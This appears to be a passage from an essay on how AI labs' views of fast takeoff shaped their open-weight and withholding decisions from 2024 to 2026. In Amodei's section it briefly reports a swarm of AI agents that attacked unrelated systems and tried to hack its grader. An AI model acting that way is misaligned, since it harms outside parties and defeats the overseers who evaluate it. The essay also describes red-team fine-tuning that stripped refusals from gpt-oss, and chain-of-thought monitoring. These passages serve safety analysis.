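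### LeCun's case against a sudden takeoff

In March 2024 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would arrive gradually. He rejected the idea that somebody would discover the secret of AGI and switch on a machine that had it. In his view, language models lacked several necessary abilities, including learning from video how the physical world works, remembering, reasoning and planning. He expected researchers to take at least a decade to develop these.

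He supported this with a comparison of data. A large language model of the time learned from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

or more than 50 times as much as the model. LeCun concluded that text alone could not teach a machine what a small child knows about the world.

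LeCun's case for openness follows partly from this gradual picture. He expected the first systems with these abilities to be about as intelligent as a cat, which would give engineers time to add guardrails and correct mistakes. He also expected many groups to build such systems, so people could use the others against one that went rogue. Open weights let more groups build them. Another of his arguments applies at any takeoff speed. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and did not want a few companies to control all of those assistants.

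The comparison of data is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff. An AI does not need to know how a cup falls off a table to write code or run experiments on other AI systems, and Anthropic's staff already say that AI makes them far more productive. Progress on the abilities LeCun lists as missing could also end in a sudden jump. If researchers had published methods for all of them but one, whoever found the last could combine it with everyone else's work, as in Bostrom's example of a small group that needs only one more idea.

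### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1. The largest version had 405 billion parameters and competed with the best closed models. He wrote that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*).

He did not mention takeoff in the letter, but two of his arguments work only if takeoff is fairly slow. He wrote that AI was so competitive that releasing one model would not give away a massive advantage over the next best. He also thought that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors. In a fast takeoff, one model could be far ahead of the next best, and a government whose model was a few months old might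 not be able to check bad actors.

His argument about China does not depend on takeoff speed. He thought closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. Closing them would therefore mainly hurt universities and small businesses.

Zuckerberg had discussed takeoff three months earlier with another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. He thought an overnight jump was unlikely because of physical constraints, such as the time it takes to build power supplies for data centres, and he expected people to have time to adjust. Despite expecting a gradual takeoff, he said Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

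Meta also had business reasons to release Llama. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor again. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost much less by giving away a model than OpenAI would have. These reasons would have favoured release whatever Zuckerberg believed about takeoff.

### What Meta kept closed

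A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but said that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say how quickly he expected self-improvement to speed up.

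Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, and reported that Meta hoped to open-source future versions. Meta's later decisions about releasing weights were mixed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | What Meta said |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Withheld | Early training had raised biological and other risks |
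| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Withheld at launch | Promised to release the weights five days later |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Released | Rated its risks "moderate or lower" |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not released at launch | Would not say whether it would release them |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Released | Had added safety training and met its thresholds for release |
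| October | Muse Wonder, a more advanced model | Withheld | Cited security and performance |

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the reason for closing Muse Spark. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him as telling Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk". He said other companies were having the same problem as their models grew. This concern about misuse would apply in a slow takeoff too.

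Meta's risk reports partly support Wang's account. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which is the area closest to takeoff. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), about a version from July, Meta rated the model's ability to escape control "moderate or lower" and said that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk in every area to that level. Some safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, work only while a model stays on its developer's computers, so a model could be acceptable as a product but too dangerous to release as weights.

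Muse Spark Open was probably the release that Meta had promised in August. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on two desktop computers. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports only that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for withholding Muse Wonder. "Security" could mean misuse or theft, and "performance" does not explain why Meta would withhold a model that performed better.

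### Did belief or business change first?

Meta was having business problems before Zuckerberg announced his caution. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Wang, its co-founder, to lead a new laboratory. In mid-July the *New York Times* reported that senior members of the laboratory had discussed abandoning Meta's largest open model, which had performed poorly in internal tests, and developing a closed one instead.

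On the day he published the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg took questions from investors. He said that Meta had never released everything, and that some models had become too large for most people to run, so the company was asking whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. This reason does not appear in the letter. He also told investors that superintelligence would raise different safety concerns.

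The Next Web (2026) interpreted the decision to keep Muse Spark closed in the same way. A company trying to catch up gives away an advantage when it releases its designs. Wang's explanation is compatible with this, since releasing a model can be dangerous and also help competitors.

Commercial reasons may also explain why Meta returned to open weights. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) described openness as a way for Meta to distribute its AI on hardware it does not control. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the move as an attempt to revive a struggling strategy. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model. Its view of takeoff is unlikely to have changed in that time, and it may have planned both steps from the start.

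Over two years, Zuckerberg went from doubting a sudden takeoff to treating self-improving AI as a serious prospect. Meta closed its models and then reopened some, while describing self-improvement in much stronger terms than before. If Zuckerberg's changing belief had determined Meta's policy, the company should have become steadily more closed. Competition explains the general pattern better, and concern about biological misuse may explain how Meta handled Muse Spark.

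### Self-improvement as a reason to spread AI

Zuckerberg's newer argument is in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter dated 10 August 2026. He accepted that self-improving AI could put one system far ahead. He wrote that a system improving its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined while running on a small part of the world's hardware.

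The arithmetic supports him. Count the world's current computing power as 1 unit, and suppose one system runs on 10% of it and becomes 100 times as efficient, while everyone else stays the same. The system then has the equivalent of 10 units against everyone else's 0.9, or 92% of the total. Even with 1% of the hardware, it would have slightly more than half. But if everyone else could use the same improvement immediately, a system with 10% of the hardware would still have only 10% of the total.

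This is an argument for openness in a fast takeoff, because sharing the improvement would stop one system from dominating. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". Like Altman in 2015, he hoped that many AI systems would keep one another in check.

Zuckerberg did not promise to publish such an improvement. He wanted Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power to pursue self-improvement while still devoting most of that power to people's own goals. He also hoped that several laboratories would reach self-improvement at about the same time. If one reached it months before the others, his balance of power would fail when it was most needed. An open model released after that would help restore the balance only if it included the improvement.

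He also argued that if billions of people used and trusted personal AI agents, developers would by definition have solved the problem of making AI serve people's interests. This does not follow, because an agent that behaves well while it is weak could behave differently once it has more power.

Zuckerberg's other claims about competition favour secrecy. He wrote that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has a reason to withhold its best model until it has a better one, and Meta withheld Muse Wonder that October. In September, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, Zuckerberg said that some of Meta's work was closed rather than open source. His answer to concentrated power depends mostly on giving people access to Meta's products, which they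 can use without being able to inspect, change or keep the model.

### Altman's two statements

Altman also became more favourable to open models as he took fast takeoff more seriously. He reported both changes on 31 January 2025, when he and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit. OpenAI's notice, *Reddit AMA with OpenAI’s Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil*, scheduled the session for 2 to 3 pm Pacific time.

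One reader asked Altman about releasing weights and publishing research. He replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that, in his personal view, the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

Altman wrote that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago". He was answering a different question, about recursive self-improvement, according to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), which reposts a TechCrunch report. McKay's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA* includes both answers. Almost exactly two years earlier, when he published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman preferred a slow takeoff.

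He did not connect the two answers. He said only that a fast takeoff was more plausible than before, not that it was likely. But if he had followed the simple rule, this change would have made him more reluctant to release weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek probably influenced Altman more. Eleven days before the session, it had released R1, a reasoning model with open weights that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public one. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that, when asked about DeepSeek, Altman said OpenAI would make better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". Once people can download a model like R1, withholding a weaker one delays very few of them. OpenAI also risked losing developers who wanted to run a model on their own computers.

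Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, suggested during the session that the company might release older models no longer among the best, which would avoid most of the conflict between Altman's two statements. In April, Altman went further, telling a TED audience that OpenAI would release a powerful open model near the frontier. He accepted that people would use it in ways he disliked. *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety* describes his justification as a shrug, since he conceded that things would go wrong but thought it would probably be mostly fine.

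### gpt-oss and its worst-case tests

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had been selling since April. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its best model, and did not release the weights.

Altman had postponed the release twice. In July he said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back. The main worry was that somebody would retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the researchers did this themselves, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

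OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they then rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the resulting models with other open models and with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas.

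The retrained model did worse than o3 in both areas. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but the researchers judged that releasing it would not substantially increase what people could already do. This test was much harder than the one OpenAI gave GPT-2, which mostly consisted of watching for misuse after each release. The result depends on how well OpenAI's researchers imitated a determined attacker, who might have better data or several more years.

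OpenAI's risk framework also includes AI self-improvement, the category most relevant to takeoff. The company found that the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b was below the "High" level in this category too. But it tested maliciously fine-tuned versions only in biology and cybersecurity, so its worst-case tests covered misuse but not takeoff.

Someone who expects a fast takeoff can consistently release a model below the frontier, which resolves most of the apparent contradiction in Altman's position. If takeoff begins inside a leading laboratory, it will probably begin with that laboratory's newest models and unpublished methods, and OpenAI released neither with gpt-oss. OpenAI also gave up little of its lead, because comparable open models already existed.

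The weights will remain available after methods improve, however, so a future training technique could make gpt-oss much more capable than it was in OpenAI's tests. But anyone with such a technique would probably apply it to the strongest open model available, which is unlikely to be one from 2025.

Altman's regret led OpenAI to resume publishing weights, but not those of its best models, and the company did not go back to explaining how it trained them.

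Meta took a larger step with Muse Spark Open, which it described as the most capable open-weight model from the United States. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that it was the strongest American open-weight model but thought it was still behind the best Chinese ones. In its announcement, Meta emphasized the model's additional safety training and invited developers to retrain it, but did not say whether it had tested what malicious retraining could do.

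### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained his reasons for openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr. He said that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects a company only temporarily, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that could keep making discoveries. In his view, the company lost little by publishing papers and releasing models, and its engineers took pride in seeing others follow their work. He described open source as more a matter of culture than of business, and said it would also help the company attract talented people.

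In 2016, OpenAI's founders had privately given recruitment as their reason for openness, and said that OpenAI would become less open as AGI came closer. Liang said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, because he thought a strong technical community was more important, and he did not say that it would become less open as AGI approached.

Liang discussed timelines in the interview but not takeoff. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years and would arrive in his lifetime. He came closest to discussing takeoff when he compared mathematics and programming to Go, where a program can check its own results and might become very intelligent by teaching itself. He did not say how quickly this could happen or whether it would affect what DeepSeek published.

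Even a short-lived secret could decide the outcome of a takeoff lasting weeks. Liang's argument about temporary protection therefore implies that he either expected slower progress or did not consider a takeoff that fast.

A later statement from DeepSeek also suggests gradual change. At a conference in China in November 2025, senior researcher Chen Deli said AI might start causing serious job losses within 5 to 10 years and could take over most of the remaining work within 10 to 20. He worried about the effect on society and thought technology companies should warn the public, but he did not present this as a reason to withhold models.

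Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has come much closer to describing a fast takeoff. In September 2025 he told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning, and that AI would go on to improve itself and surpass people. Once AI passed a certain point, he said, technology would advance faster than anyone could imagine. In the same speech he said Alibaba had chosen an open approach for its Qwen models and wanted them to become the Android of the AI era.

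Google gives away the core of Android and earns money from services that run on it. Alibaba rents out computers, so it can profit when other companies use Qwen, even if they pay nothing for the model. Wu expected self-improving AI and supported open weights for commercial reasons. He did not discuss whether a fast takeoff would make the weights dangerous.

### The July 2026 letter

By the summer of 2026, some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026)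 reports 235 signatories by 2 August, and the total later passed 270.

The signatories did not mention takeoff. They argued that open weights let businesses and universities use AI without training a model from scratch, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They mentioned "self-improving models" once, as something a company using open weights could own.

They acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies may be hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create a few points of failure. The first two arguments are weaker if takeoff is fast, because defence and repairs take time.

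Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed with much of what the signatories wrote about access, competition and customers' control.

He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and gain permanent military superiority. He thought whether a model had open weights was irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for China's army. He wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips and to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. He wrote that distillation could bring China's best models within a few months of America's.

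His other fear was misuse, especially in biology, and he also mentioned models with goals people did not intend. He did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought the tests would eventually have to include China.

| Subject | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
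| Takeoff speed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology, so test models before release |
| Competition | Open weights lower costs and prevent dependence on a few suppliers | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Foreign rivals | Early restrictions could drive innovation overseas | Restrict chips and large-scale distillation, whether or not models are open |
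| Distillation | A legitimate technique, with targeted rules for unlawful uses | Supports targeted rules, and wants to stop large-scale operations |

Takeoff speed affects how serious some of these dangers are. A few months' lead could bring permanent superiority only if AI were improving very quickly or the leader could stop others from catching up. Amodei had good reason to consider this, since he had written in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. But he did not cite that forecast when he argued against open weights in July. He may have thought that officials would find arguments about chips and biological weapons more persuasive, or that the policies he wanted did not depend on the forecast.

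Both sides also took positions that suited their businesses. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers that customers can use to run open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free alternatives, although Amodei denied that he was trying to protect its business. Google and OpenAI also sold mostly closed models, but the letter did not commit them to releasing any particular weights.

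## What have labs withheld since they began to expect self-improving AI?

In 2016 Sutskever told OpenAI's other founders that they should share less as AI came closer. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to release nothing before its first product, which would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else up until then".

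The founders wrote that this plan would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure and spare them the distraction of product cycles. They did not mention takeoff speed, although the plan makes more sense if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, rivals would transform the economy with weaker systems years before Safe Superintelligence sold anything. The public would also see none of the company's work until it released its most powerful system, the kind of shock Altman had wanted to avoid.

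In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever partly retreated from the plan to go straight to superintelligence. He still saw merit in it because it kept the company out of day-to-day competition. But he said he might change course because timelines could turn out to be long and because it would be valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He now thought it more important to release AI in steps and in advance, since people find it hard to imagine systems that do not exist yet.

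Sutskever had not become more willing to publish his research. When Patel asked about one technical question, he said he had many opinions on it but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". His position was close to OpenAI's in 2023, when the company released products gradually and kept the science private. His reasons for the retreat concerned timelines and public understanding, so it is little evidence of how fast he expected takeoff to be.

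### Mythos Preview

Early in 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company replaced this policy on 24 February and argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Anthropic called this a "collective action problem", because the risk of catastrophe depends on several developers.

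Two months later, in April, Anthropic withheld a model anyway, giving Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of selected organizations instead of the public. The reason was cyber risk, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on LessWrong. The organizations could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploited them, and Anthropic could watch how they used it. Anthropic reported that the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, and that patching them became harder than finding them.

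Anthropic restricted outsiders' use of Mythos Preview, as a lab worried about hackers would. Fear of takeoff does not explain the decision, because a lab that feared the model would speed up self-improvement would have restricted its own researchers first. Anthropic's researchers were already using the model to build AI, and in March the company polled its research staff on how much they gained from it.

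### What Anthropic reported in June

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic published several measurements of how much AI was speeding up its own development. Each came with a caveat.

- **Code.** In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The true share may have been higher, because the company's method missed some of Claude's work. Its leaders had put the figure at 90% or more, counting scripts and experiments.
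- **Output per engineer.** The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.
- **Optimization.** Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster.
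- **Research.** Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The evidence on judgment was weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had Claude suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

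These figures cannot simply be multiplied together, because the parts of a job that have not sped up limit the whole. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cited. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a lab's research and people do the rest at their old pace. An eightfold gain on that 80% makes the lab 3.3 times as fast, and a 52-fold gain makes it only 4.6 times as fast. It can never be more than 5 times as fast until AI takes over some of the remaining work. Anthropic had already found that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

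The company thought AI development would probably become largely automated while people continued to choose its direction. It was less sure whether AI would design its own successors. But Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Anthropic did not slow down in response. It wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's statement was not "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic could easily accept this condition in June, because no system existed for checking whether other developers had stopped.

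### Withholding help from other developers

That month Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a public model as capable as Mythos but with new safeguards. One made it less useful for "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large language models. Anthropic would not tell users when this happened. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison thought Anthropic's justification for the safeguard, recursive self-improvement, was "pretty science-fiction".

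In June, Anthropic cited self-improvement as a reason for withholding help from other developers, though its own researchers had used a model of the same class for this kind of work. The safeguard makes sense if the main danger is a takeoff at a careless rival, and it would also protect Anthropic's business. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially Chinese ones, using Claude to build competing models.

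Researchers protested, and on 10 June Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite restriction. He wrote that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it to develop frontier AI, and that everyone else should have access to it. He thought the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but a competitor could use the model to build a better one. Still, his rule would at least have applied to the lab most likely to start a takeoff.

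### Evidence that outsiders could not see

OpenAI reported in early September that its research was speeding up. According to Fortune (2026), its researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours.

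The most independent estimate came from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

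Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Either fear of a fast takeoff or ordinary rivalry would explain the redactions.

Anthropic had also told the public slightly less than it knew. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with a private version of the report that METR had read, in which Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2 and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was not false, but it would have left readers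 more confident than Anthropic was that the figure was below 2.

### Pachocki's promise

On 6 September OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expected the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023. He did not think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

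He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling means training AI with more computing power, so this promise was about what OpenAI would build, whereas its decisions on GPT-2 and GPT-4 had been about what it would publish. He did not say when withholding would be needed or name any training run that OpenAI had delayed.

In the same essay Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company was directing its research towards self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. It was giving this priority over making its models better at mathematics, although he did not think greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for the field as a whole. His other argument for speed was that people would need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems from other AI.

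Pachocki also explained why, since 2024, OpenAI had not shown customers the full written chain of thought in which its reasoning models work through problems. OpenAI monitors this text for signs that a model is misbehaving. If customers could see it all, he argued, the company would come under pressure to train the model to make the text look acceptable, which would make it less informative. He said stopping competitors from training on the text was a secondary reason. By September, he wrote, OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less.

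### What changed Amodei's mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Christiano had made a similar argument in 2023.

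Two things had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some belonging to Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take control of much of the internet.

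The first of these reasons is directly about takeoff. The second is about control, but it becomes more urgent if AI is improving quickly.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access that employees have, democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of AI, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not itself slow a company down, though evaluators can find out whether the company is keeping a promise to do so.

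### The delay and the waiting period

Amodei went further on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced several kinds of restraint, which news reports tended to merge. Anthropic had delayed the start of training by six weeks, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented this as a delay to a model's release, as did the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

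| Measure | What Anthropic held back | Reason it gave | Does it slow self-improvement at Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in general releases | Customers' use of new models | The filters that detect misuse were not good enough | No |
| Limited internal deployment | Employees' use of one new model | More time for testing, monitoring and controls | Yes |
| Later pretraining | The next model | Security of the weights, and alignment | Yes |
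| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Preventing self-improvement from running out of control | Yes |

A lab that withholds a model from customers can still use it for research, perhaps with chips that would otherwise have served those customers. Delaying release can slow other developers, who might have used the model or trained on its output, and it costs the lab revenue that could have paid for more chips. But the lab can use the model to help build a successor as soon as the model is ready. To slow that work, the lab has to train the model later or limit how its own staff use it.

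Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, from November to January. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, for example, the delay would cut it in half.

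The AI Futures Project, which models how AI could speed up its own development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic had not stopped its other research, so most of the work that leads to better AI would continue. Both men could be right, since six weeks may matter a good deal to a company's market position while barely changing when self-improvement gets out of control.

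One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the pause wasn't real, because Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. The company's embedded evaluators could check whether the pause was real, if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

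Anthropic used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Nolan reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those transfers may slow development more than the delay does.

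Anthropic's waiting period is aimed directly at takeoff. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called this an experiment. He wanted a law requiring every developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a government agency able to extend the wait.

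A fixed wait has more effect when takeoff is faster. The table shows how many times longer each generation of AI would take, for a given build time, if the lab could do nothing useful during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.08 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |
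| 7 days | 3 times | 9.6 times | 14 times |

The rule hardly slows a lab down if AI improves gradually, but if each new model could build a better one within a week, the 90-day wait would cut the number of generations a year from 52 to fewer than four. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could continue with the previous model while they wait. A lab could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements and not treating any of them as a new frontier model.

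The AI Futures Project estimated that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. This estimate assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and it is very uncertain. Lifland, who reported the estimates, welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait. The group preferred to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. It thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

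Anthropic adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, although Amodei recommended at least 60. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A law would also apply to Anthropic's American rivals, whereas a voluntary wait gives them time to catch up. Anthropic had used the same reasoning in February when it gave up its promise to pause. Two weeks may be roughly the longest wait the company thought it could accept alone.

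The waiting period is still better evidence than Mythos Preview that a belief about takeoff affected what a lab did. Amodei said self-improvement was the reason, and restricting its own research gave Anthropic no obvious commercial advantage. He also changed his mind before he changed the policy. In March, before he reported any such worry about the pace, Anthropic's researchers were free to use Mythos Preview in their work.

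He also faced other pressures. Nolan noted that several safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, that more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of its market debut, and that the Center for AI Safety had organized a statement calling it unsafe. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading does not show what the delay will cost, but Anthropic may have gained some goodwill for a fairly small sacrifice.

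### Should the strongest models stay inside?

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were discussing whether to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. Others thought the companies should not train new ones at all.

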